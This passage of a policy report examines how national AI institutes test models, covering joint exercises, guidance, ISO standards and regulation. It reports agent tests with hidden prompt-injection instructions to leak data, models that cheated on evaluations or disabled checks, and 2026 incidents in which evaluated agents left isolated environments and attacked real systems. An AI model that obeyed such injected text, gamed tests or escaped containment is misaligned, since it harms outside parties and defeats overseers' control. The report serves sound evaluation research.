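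On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Their results still differed by more than 5 percentage points. The teams compared code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long they allowed its reasoning to be. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2% after the correction, close to the American 96.4%. The British score was 94.8%, and its 1.6-point gap from the American score was still larger than the two institutes' stated margins of error combined.

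The differences on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, came from deliberate choices. Its scores combine the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The American team spent more time on detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and got 82.7. With a pass mark of 80 in all three countries, the same model would have passed in the United States but failed in Britain and Singapore.

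The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the worked examples were always in English, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. The Network concluded that native speakers should help with such tests.

### February 2025: ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, which tested whether models' safeguards work outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The institutes translated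 or checked more than 6,000 prompts.

Speakers of each language and a third AI model judged whether the answers were acceptable. On the human ratings, the two models gave acceptable answers 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, and protection against jailbreaking was weakest. Privacy was a surprising exception, where they did worse in English than in several other languages.

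The automated judge disagreed with human judges in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common disagreements were over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. In one case, a user had a named person's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would need. The automated judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human judge thought the answer encouraged the user. If developers relied on such an automated judge, they could improve a model's score just by adding more warnings.

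Translation also caused problems. Canadian annotators working on Cantonese found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* didn't test for copyright violation in Canada, where his work had been out of copyright since 2016. The Network had nothing like Regulation No. 157's list of countries whose local rules a car meets, so its annotators had to settle such cases by discussion.

### July 2025: agents that commit fraud or leak data

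In the largest exercise, the institutes moved from testing chatbots to testing *agents*, models that can use tools and carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the exercise in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Singapore led the tests on fraud and data leaks, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tools were simulated, so no agent could send real money.

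In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. A third group contained traps, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which included a password.

The stronger agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the weaker one 23%. An agent could fail by behaving unsafely, but also by refusing an innocent request or being unable to get a tool to work. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks broke down for such technical reasons. The French team therefore found a single pass rate extremely difficult to interpret and wanted a separate one for each kind of task.

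For example, the weaker agent did 8 points better on data leaks in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the agent was simply worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected models to become less safe in the language as their Farsi improved.

Automated scoring was also less reliable than it had been for chatbots, although the models and tasks had changed too. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives average disagreement rates with human annotators of about 23% for one automated judge and 28% for the other. In most languages, the automated judges were more lenient than the annotators. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and both judges rated the request harmless. Human annotators also disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the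 name.

With 156 tasks, each run once, a pass rate of 46% has a sampling error of about 8 points either way. Many of the differences between languages are no larger than that.

### July 2025: agents that hack

UK AISI led the cybersecurity part. The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them. The institutes tested two open-weight models, called E and F, on hacking puzzles that required finding a hidden string of text. The puzzles came from two benchmarks, Intercode with 79 tasks and the harder Cybench with 40. The institutes gave each agent ten attempts per task and then changed one setting at a time.

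| What changed | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Large: model E solved 67.5% on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, model F 56.5% and 8.2% |
| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost none |
| Extra instructions on how to reason | No significant effect |
| Removing one programming tool | No significant effect, because the agents found ways round it |
| Temperature (how random the model's output is) | Higher values reduced one model's success but not the other's |
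| Number of attempts | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |

Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about which of the anonymised models was sensitive to temperature. They name model E in their statistical analysis but model F in their list of key findings, and UK AISI's summary repeats the claim about F. The detailed data support E, whose average score on Intercode fell by 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15.

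Some of the tasks were faulty. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. An automated search found signs of similar faults in the test environment in 13% of model E's failed attempts and 40% of model F's. These faults may have made model F look less capable than it was, though they didn't necessarily make the tasks impossible, since better agents might have found a way round them.

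On about half of the Intercode tasks, the agents succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. The fraud and language tests relied on a single run, so their result for any one task could easily have been different on another run.

### What the exercises say about comparing countries

The United States helped lead the pilot but is the only one of the ten founding members that didn't take part in either later exercise. American work still had a role, since the version of Cybench used came from CAISI. The United States and the United Kingdom, the two countries with the best access to unreleased models, also kept working together, and NIST lists another joint project with UK AISI in 2026.

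Only the pilot directly tested whether separate institutes get the same result. In the language tests and the tests on fraud and leaks, Singapore ran the models, while other members mostly translated the tasks and judged the answers. Japan and Australia repeated the language tests in Japanese and Mandarin, and some members checked Singapore's English ratings. Sharing the work this way was sensible, but it can't show that nine institutes working alone would have agreed.

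Naming a model and a benchmark is closer to what PEGASUS calls a logical scenario than to a concrete one. Another institute can't reproduce the score without the exact instructions, number of examples, token limit, scaffold and method of extracting answers. If people or another model judge the answers, it also needs the instructions given to those judges. Mutual recognition of AI evaluations would require a text that fixed all these settings, and developers could then tune their models to them.

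### What the institutes test in 2026

The scores from these exercises are now mainly of historical interest, because the models have improved so much since. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes UK AISI's set of 95 hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level tasks.

UK AISI also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. They are easier than well-defended real networks because they don't yet include human defenders or penalties for setting off alarms. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range the institute had built.

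The token limit matters far more now than it did in July 2025. When UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, it allowed 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit in the joint exercise, and the model's performance was still improving when it reached that limit. Seah and colleagues had warned that their finding might not apply to more capable models. An institute that had adopted the 2.5 million token limit as a standard would now seriously underestimate what models can do.

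Evaluators also have to check how a model obtained its score before relying on it, because the model may have cheated. UK AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating, and all five tried to get round the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

In July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a UK AISI test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute runs such tests with some safety filters off and with access to the open internet to learn what an attacker could do with the models. After the incident, the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and began to monitor runs in real time. By October it could resume most of its work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating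 dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Singapore and South Korea have meanwhile dealt with one weakness of the 2025 pass rates. For each of the 12 tasks in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, their institutes wrote one set of conditions for whether the agent did the job correctly and another for whether it handled the data safely. Agents sometimes finished the job but still mishandled the data.

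## 2025 to 2026: AI test practice moves towards guidance, standards and law

When the Network's members met in San Diego in December 2025, they removed "safety" from its name and made the UK its coordinator. The change gave the Network no new powers. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a press release from the UK science department (DSIT), presents the renaming as a sharper focus on the science of measurement.

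The first joint advice, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, came in February 2026. It lists eight areas of agreement. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before starting, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should test either the model's best performance or its likely performance in everyday use, depending on the purpose. Even on a small budget, they should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts. They should estimate uncertainty, report each evaluation separately and write headline findings that policymakers can understand. The eighth area is testing across languages and cultures. Several of these points match problems that arose in the joint exercises.

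None of the eight contains a number, which probably made agreement easier. The members left five questions open:

- whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm;
- what to do first when money and time are short;
- how much to publish;
- how flexible report templates should be;
- how to test a whole product and not only the model inside it.

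CAISI gives the United States more of the credit for the list. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the agency says that it founded the Network, that the consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", and that it will keep advocating for American interests there. In the British account, the UK is leading the work to turn the principles into detailed guidance. Both accounts seem fair, because the UK coordinated a text that draws heavily on an American one.

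### An American draft becomes the Network's guidance

The American text is NIST AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI published on 30 January 2026, two weeks before the list of principles. It covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software scores the model's answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described the practices as preliminary and voluntary and invited comments until 31 March.

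In July the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed *Best Practice* (2026), a 20-page guide for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations have built. The guide refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 for more detail at almost every stage. Its bibliography lists NIST AI 800-2 as an initial public draft, so the Network based its first guidance on a document that CAISI had not finished.

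| | NIST AI 800-2 (January draft) | Network guidance (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Technical staff at developers, companies that use AI, and third-party evaluators | Third-party evaluators |
| Objectives and choice of benchmarks | First part | Kept |
| Principles for designing a test | Comparability, external validity, cost control, performance optimisation | Keeps the first three and turns the fourth into a longer section on elicitation |
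| Running and debugging the test | Second part | Kept |
| Analysing and reporting results | Third part | No separate part, and interpretation is out of scope |
| Agents | Included | Out of scope |

The guidance is most useful on comparability. The Network separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators score them. Evaluators should always score every model the same way, but they may vary the instructions if the aim is to find out what each model can do. This is because an instruction that suits one model may confuse another, whose answers would then reveal little about its ability.

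The guidance wouldn't have removed the disagreement over the reading test in the Network's 2024 pilot. The British and American teams could both have followed it and still published the same two scores, though readers would have known why the scores differed because the teams would have documented their different instructions.

### The added advice on elicitation

The Network's main addition to the American text is advice on elicitation, much of it from UK AISI. In elicitation, evaluators try out instructions and settings, keep what works and then measure the result. They risk keeping what happened to work only on the tasks they tried.

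Suppose a model can solve half of all tasks of a certain kind. An evaluator tests it on the same 100 tasks with 20 versions of the instructions, none of which is really better than the others. Each score will vary by chance, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the 20 results are independent, the highest will be about 59% on average, so reporting it would overstate the model's success rate by about 9 points. In practice the overstatement would be smaller, because using the same tasks makes the results partly correlated.

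The Network's remedy is to divide the tasks into three separate sets. Evaluators use two to five tasks to get an initial sense of the model's behaviour. They use another 70 to 80% to tune the instructions and settings. They don't look at the remaining 20 to 30% until the tuning is over, and only those tasks count towards the published score.

Using most of the tasks for tuning makes the final score less precise. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way with 100 tasks and about 20 points with 25. Cybench, the harder hacking benchmark in the 2025 exercise, has 40 tasks, so an evaluator who followed the rule of thumb would publish a result based on 8 to 12 of them. The Network says that the percentages are only a starting point and that a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. But benchmarks for the most advanced abilities are often small, because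 good tasks are expensive to write.

Evaluators also have to choose how to combine repeated attempts. A model that solves a task on 20% of its attempts has an average score of 20%. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in five, a measure known as pass@5, is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Its chance of succeeding in most of the five is about 6%. The 67% is the relevant figure for someone worried about a hacker who can keep trying, while a company that wants to automate its accounts needs the 6%. The Network asks evaluators to choose the measure that fits their purpose and to name it in their report.

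The same model can perform differently depending on which company's servers run it, because a provider may compress the model or shorten the text it can handle. Answers can also vary from run to run, even at a temperature of zero, which should make the output predictable. The Network advises evaluators to record the provider, the model version and all the settings, and to compare early results with the developer's own scores in case the model is running in a degraded state.

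When another AI model scores the answers, evaluators should check a representative sample of its decisions against human judgement, and can use that sample to correct the overall result. Suppose an automated judge accepts 60% of 1,000 answers. People check 100 of these, and the judge's acceptance rate on those 100 is 10 percentage points higher than theirs. The corrected estimate is about 50%. The automated judges in the 2025 agent tests disagreed with people in roughly a quarter of cases, so such corrections could be large.

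### What the guidance leaves out

Testing in several languages was one of the eight principles agreed in February, and Singapore had led two large exercises on it, but the July guidance contains no specific advice about it. The guidance also leaves out tests of safeguards, studies of whether AI helps people do harmful things, and measures of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do.

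The biggest omission from the guidance is agents, which the institutes had been testing together since 2025. The Network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and outside research on agents, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives them priority in the next round of guidance. Starting with simpler tests made it easier to finish a first document in seven months, but left the guidance weakest on agents, the systems that governments now worry about most.

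Researchers at Princeton University found a different gap in the American draft. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that benchmarks measure how often an AI system succeeds but show too little about how reliable it is. For example, two agents could have the same average score of 70%. If one always fails on the same 30% of tasks, a company can give those tasks to people. If the other fails on a different 30% each time, nobody knows when to check its work.

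The Princeton team tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. The team measured reliability by whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes with small changes in wording or conditions, can predict when it will fail, and avoids serious harm when it does. The four measures came partly from engineering standards for aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, including ISO/PAS 21448, which auditors must know under the UN regulation on automated lane keeping.

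The researchers wanted NIST to make reliability a fifth design principle and to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. The Network's guidance only partly matches this proposal. It recommends repeated runs, but mainly to reduce uncertainty, and lists the Princeton research as further reading on agents. The Princeton study used a limited set of benchmarks, and the team calls its findings preliminary, but the distinction between the two agents doesn't depend on those findings.

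Members have tried to answer some of February's open questions in separate posts. The French institute advises evaluators with little money to start from the decision the results will inform, and to run cheap tests before expensive ones. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should share enough for others to understand and trust a result. According to AISI's summary, they could still withhold dangerous material, such as test questions on chemical or biological weapons. That exception is reasonable, but it applies to the tests that outsiders would most like to check.

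The guidance is voluntary. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published it in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. Customers could give it more force by writing it into contracts. In the United States, NIST has agreed with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, that CAISI will support the evaluation of AI that the government buys. If purchasers required tests to follow NIST AI 800-2, sellers would have to comply even if no law required it.

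### Who is writing the ISO standards

Standards on AI testing come from SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In October 2024 it decided to collect its work on the subject in a series numbered 42119, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). Germany abstained and nobody objected. The parts of the series with a known national origin or editor are these:

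| Part | Subject | Who proposed or edits it | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | South Korea proposed it, and a Korean and a British expert edited it | Published November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation | An Indian expert was co-editor in 2024 | Second final draft, February 2026 |
| 7 | Red teaming | South Korea proposed and edits it | In drafting, due December 2027 |
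| 8 | Text-based generative AI | Singapore proposed it | In drafting |
| 10 and 11 | Shared concepts, and benchmarks | South Korea plans to lead both | Planned |

South Korea began contributing to this work well before it had an AI safety institute. ETRI, a government-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications, traces Part 2 to more than five years of work, partly through two Korean projects on testing AI in medical devices. The projects therefore helped produce an international standard on AI testing, though they dealt with medical software rather than chatbots.

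Part 2 applies an existing set of software-testing standards to AI. According to ISO (2025), testers choose their methods based on a system's risks. ETRI's list of additions for AI includes checking the quality of the training data, looking for bias against particular groups, trying inputs designed to fool the model, and monitoring whether performance declines after release.

Nationality is only a rough guide to influence in this work. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists Stuart Reid, who edited Part 2 with ETRI's Jeon Jong-hong, as a convenor from BSI, the British standards body. He is also technical director of a software-testing company that ETRI counts among its start-ups. The group's other convenor also came from BSI, so British experts have led the meetings at which Korea's proposals became standards.

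Part 3 covers ways of showing that an AI system meets its requirements, such as mathematical proof, simulation and evaluation. ISO/IEC records show that the first final draft went back to the committee in October 2025, and that ISO/IEC registered a second in February 2026.

Part 7 covers *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. ETRI proposed this standard too, according to Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*. The scope published by ISO/IEC includes how to identify risks, choose lines of attack and plan the work. The standard is due in December 2027, which is a long way off for a field where the joint exercises of 2025 already look dated.

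At the meeting that created the series, the committee also called a ballot on a separate specification for assessing the reliability of AI systems, with an Indian expert proposed as editor, over the objections of Australia, the UK and the United States. The resolution doesn't include their reasons. The committee also set up a joint group to write a framework for schemes that certify AI systems. This framework could eventually matter more than any one test method, because certifiers need rules for deciding whose tests to accept.

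NIST has been preparing its own material for this process. In 2025 it published an outline for a "zero draft", an early text on AI testing intended to fit with present and future ISO/IEC standards. In August 2026 it published another draft for comment, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which addresses the problem that different uses of AI need different tests.

### What Singapore's AI Verify supplied

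Part 8 has the closest connection to the AI safety institutes. It covers systems that take a written prompt and produce text, such as chatbots, summarisers and programs that write code. Singapore presented the proposal as the first international standard of its kind when it hosted SC 42's meeting in April 2026.

*Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release from the government agencies IMDA and EnterpriseSG, says the standard builds on three Singaporean projects: the AI Verify toolkit, a "starter kit" for testing applications based on language models, and the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The proposal itself, BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, cites a wider set of sources: the Network's first two joint exercises, a red-teaming guide from Japan's institute, and two test programs, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect.

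AI Verify and its related projects therefore gave Singapore the experience and much of the method for its proposal, but not a finished draft. The proposal doesn't reproduce AI Verify's tests, and ISO lists a draft prepared by a working group, where experts from other countries can change what Singapore proposed. The starter kit has also influenced work outside ISO. The Network's guidance refers to it three times, including on how many times to repeat a test and how to use automated judges.

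The proposal explicitly avoids quantities, such as a minimum number of prompts. It will describe what a good assessment has to consider and leave the figures to others, as ISO did with test hours in its standard for self-driving cars. This makes sense for chatbots, because a number chosen in 2026 might be useless by the time Part 8 appears. But two laboratories could both follow Part 8, one using 50 prompts and the other 5,000, and reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot.

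### European standards and the Code of Practice

Part 2 has less legal effect in Europe than ETRI claims. ETRI says it supplies testing standards that Korean law and the EU's AI Act require for high-risk systems. Under the Act, however, a company can presume that it complies only if it follows a harmonised European standard, which the Commission has formally recognised for the purpose. Publication alone doesn't give an ISO specification that status.

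The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, but not for general-purpose models. A separate European standard, EN 304 223, sets a baseline for the cybersecurity of AI. The AI Standards Hub reported that the British science department and its partners would promote training to help organisations use it. The standard is about protecting AI systems from attack, so evaluators can't use it to measure whether a model is dangerous.

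The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't set out those methods. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills part of this gap. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act's mandatory duties.

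The Network's guidance notes that an appendix to the Code requires evaluations to have three properties. The joint exercises include an example of what can go wrong with each.

*Internal validity* means that the result is correct for the test itself. One hacking task in 2025 gave agents the wrong file name, and some failed because of the evaluators' mistake.

*External validity* means that a test result also holds outside the test. An agent that breaks into a simulated network with no human defenders might not get into a real one.

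*Reproducibility* means that another team can obtain the same result. In the Network's pilot, three institutes initially couldn't do so on school mathematics.

Under the Code, developers should also elicit their models' abilities properly and, in most cases, involve independent evaluators. The institutes' methods come closest to having legal force here. A developer who tuned and scored a model on the same tasks would struggle to defend the result as internally valid, and the Network's three-way split avoids this problem. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* offers similar advice for the same purpose, organised by the stages of designing, preparing, running and documenting a test. The EU AI Office belongs to the Network and contributed to its series of posts, so its staff know these methods well. But the Commission isn't obliged to accept a result just because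 the developer followed the Network's guidance.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Those investigations could show officially for the first time what the EU considers an adequate evaluation.

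### The American framework and the Manchester Compact

The United States has formally kept testing voluntary. CAISI signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly rejected a licensing requirement.

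Events soon cast doubt on the term "voluntary". Later in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of one of its models at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

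A company in this position has a strong reason to cooperate, but it can't look up the test it has to pass. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The government's decisions about releases have real force, but it has not published its method for making them. NIST AI 800-2 is public but has no legal force, and outsiders can't confirm whether CAISI follows its own recommended practices in these reviews. The EU, by contrast, has public duties and penalties but little practice so far in applying them.

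On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that the UK would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Including independent checks could give the institutes' methods a place in an agreement between governments, including China, which belongs to the G20 but was not a founding member of the Network. The compact is still a proposal, with no agreed test methods and no mechanism for accepting another country's results. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, so UK AISI may have to keep relying on developers' goodwill for some time.

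### Test environments after the 2026 incidents

Until the summer of 2026, evaluators worried mainly that a faulty test environment would distort their scores. The Network's guidance accordingly advises them to turn off internet access where it isn't essential and to isolate the test carefully, because models may search for answers online, find solution files or disable the checks that would show they had failed. It mentions the security benefits of isolation only in its glossary, and leaves it to other documents to explain how to set up isolated environments for agents.

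In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

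A faulty test environment could now harm people who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI tightened its controls after its own incident that July, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October. These are the organisations' own practices, not legal requirements, but they amount to a new condition for a competent test: the evaluator has to show that the agent can't get out of the test environment.

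That condition conflicts with the need for realistic tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the Hugging Face incident strengthened calls for test environments that resemble the real world more closely and give models fewer chances to manipulate the test. An agent cut off from the internet is safer to test, but it may behave differently when connected. A realistic imitation of the internet would help with both problems, but it is expensive to build and a capable model may notice that it is fake. The Network's guidance warns that models can behave differently when they suspect a test, and that a model may suspect one without saying so.

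NIST's new programme will test models on data their developers have never seen, so that a model can't score well by memorising the answers. This should make the scores more trustworthy, but it does nothing to contain an agent. The programme will start with models that handle both images and text.

It is unclear whether European law covers the environments in which developers test AI models. By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Act would govern how well a developer evaluates a model it sells in Europe, but not whether the model can break into other people's computers during the evaluation.

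## Whose methods become the global default, and why

Japan's driver model, Germany's cut-in formula and an American draft on AI benchmarks all entered international texts, while many competent rivals did not. Political scientists have studied why some methods win out over others in older industries, and they disagree.

In *Standards for global markets*, Büthe and Mattli (2010) argue that a country's influence over international standards depends on how well its own institutions fit the international body that sets them. They call this institutional complementarity, and tested it against two other views. One is that experts look for the best technical solution and their nationality hardly matters, and the other is that powerful states get the standards they want. ISO works in stages, rewards early involvement and expects each country to present a single position. European countries usually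 have a single national standards body organised much like ISO. The United States has several hundred competing standards organisations, which tend to share news from ISO only with their own members.

In 2001 and 2002 Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers at American, British, German, Spanish and Swedish firms in five industries, including chemicals, steel and medical devices. They received 1,385 replies, a response rate of 32%.

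| | American firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Expect more standards to come from the international level | 87% | 95% |
| Think standards should come first and foremost from that level | 52% | 93% |
| Know of a new standard by the last stage at which they can still influence it | Under 70% | 83% |
| Often ask their national standards body to step in | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Often ask a government department to step in | 0.2% | 1.6% |

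If experts simply found the best solution, American firms would have no particular reason to object. Büthe and Mattli regard the United States and Europe as evenly matched, so the two sides should do about equally well if power decided the outcome. Few firms turned to their governments anyway. A European firm was 6.9 percentage points more likely than an American one to take part "often", after allowing for exports, firm size and several other differences.

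The survey's figures on timing and involvement are better evidence than the opinions it collected. A Swedish firm has more foreign markets nearby than a firm in Ohio, and may favor international standards for that reason alone. The survey is also old, relies on self-reports, and didn't include carmakers or software companies. At the UN, unlike at ISO, governments vote.

### Six methods and the advantages behind them

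We can use the histories of vehicle and AI testing to roughly test these ideas and some simpler ones, such as the advantage of holding the chair or arriving with a finished draft.

| Method | Early, usable draft | Own data | Post held | Industry at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese driver model | Yes | Yes | Co-chair of the testing group | United behind it | UN guidance |
| German cut-in formula | Yes | None evident | Secretary of the drafting group | Position unclear | Binding UN rule |
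| European Fuzzy Safety Model | No, it came after the first vote | No | None evident | Associations raised concerns | UN guidance, beside the Japanese model |
| Japanese scenario method at ISO | Yes | Yes | Project leader | United behind it | Mostly optional annexes |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Yes | Not needed | None; the UK coordinates the Network | No common position evident | Basis for voluntary guidance |
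| Singapore's proposal on text-based AI | Not a full one | Yes, from the joint exercises | Proposer | Position unclear | ISO is drafting it |

Japan had all these advantages at once in 2020, so we can't tell from its success which of them mattered. Cases where a country had some of the advantages but not others are more useful.

Having a finished draft ready looks like the strongest reason a method becomes the global default. Both methods in the 2020 regulation reached the drafters while parts of the text were still empty, and NIST had a public draft ready when the AI institutes wanted guidance within months. ISO's rules favour early proposals even more, because a committee can't reopen what it settled at an earlier stage unless members reject the whole draft. In the survey, 73% of American firms and 79% of European ones said early involvement was important when they managed to change a standard.

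The draft has to be something a committee can use, though. PEGASUS started more than two years before SAKURA, but the Japanese were the ones who brought a simulated driver to Geneva. The Fuzzy Safety Model was added late, and only alongside the model it was meant to improve on. An early draft doesn't keep its place forever, either, since the UN's 2026 regulation has no equivalent of the Japanese numbers.

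Data explain what is in the Japanese model better than they explain why it succeeded. The United States had SHRP2's recordings but didn't turn them into a driver model for the UN. The European Commission's JRC supported its own model with other people's drone recordings of German motorways. Exclusive data can also keep a method from spreading. For example, no other institute can adopt CAISI's PortBench because its tasks are secret.

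Many people in Washington worry about who chairs standards committees. According to *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*, China has increased its leadership positions at ISO and the IEC, ISO's electrical counterpart, by a factor of between five and 17 over a few decades. *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that such posts don't amount to influence. A chair can shape the agenda and the order of speakers, but has to work with what the members bring. *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (Baron and Kanevskaia, 2021) gives chairs more weight. It calls the chairs of working groups pivotal and points out that many are affiliated with a company or other party that has a stake in the result.

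On balance, the vehicle record supports ITIF's position. Canada and the Netherlands co-chaired the testing group alongside Japan without supplying a driver model, and a Japanese co-chair presented the 2026 drafts, which no longer contained the pass marks. NIST also succeeded in a network that Britain coordinates. Germany is a counterexample, since it was secretary of the drafting group and its formula ended up in the main text. But countries that already have a method are probably more likely to volunteer for these posts, so some of the apparent influence of chairs may be a result of who volunteers.

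A united home industry explains Japan's case well. The carmakers' association, the economy ministry and the research institute presented one method in both Geneva and ISO, much as Büthe and Mattli would recommend. NIST's case is also consistent with their theory, even though the United States has the most fragmented standards system in their survey. The theory is about how well a country fits a particular international organisation. The United States fits ISO badly, but the Network consists of government bodies, and there it has one agency that can speak for it.

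Technical merit explains the spread of tools better than the spread of pass marks. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) distinguishes standards that people adopt because compatibility benefits everyone from those that need enforcement because following them costs money. The scenario file formats and Britain's Inspect software are of the first kind. A driver model is of the second, and the Japanese one stayed in the regulation after researchers had shown that it was weak in fast cut-ins. Merit is still an entry requirement. Büthe and Mattli note that ISO can overrule an objection made without technical reasons.

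### Market size

The best-known theory of regulatory power relies on none of this. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that the EU sets rules for the world without needing anyone's agreement, because companies that want its customers follow its rules and then find it simpler to follow them everywhere. In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for this "Brussels effect":

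- a large consumer market;
- the institutions to regulate it;
- the political will to make strict rules;
- a target that can't move away, as consumers can't but capital can;
- production that companies can't easily divide between markets.

Vehicle emissions fit the theory closely. *EU effect*, a study published by the JRC, used emissions data to trace the spread of rules from the two main markets, Europe and North America. Carmakers exported cars built to those rules even to countries that didn't require them, because they found this cheaper than also building a dirtier version.

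Automated driving hardly fits Bradford's account. The EU had enough votes to block the 2020 regulation, yet it let the Japanese numbers through despite its own researchers' doubts. Two years later it copied the UN's cut-in formula into its law for driverless vehicles, changing one constant. Bradford's last condition helps to explain this. A clean engine is clean in any country, but a self-driving car has to obey local traffic law, so its maker must adapt it to each market anyway. She also expects the EU to turn to treaties when its exporters face different rules abroad, which is the German carmakers' position.

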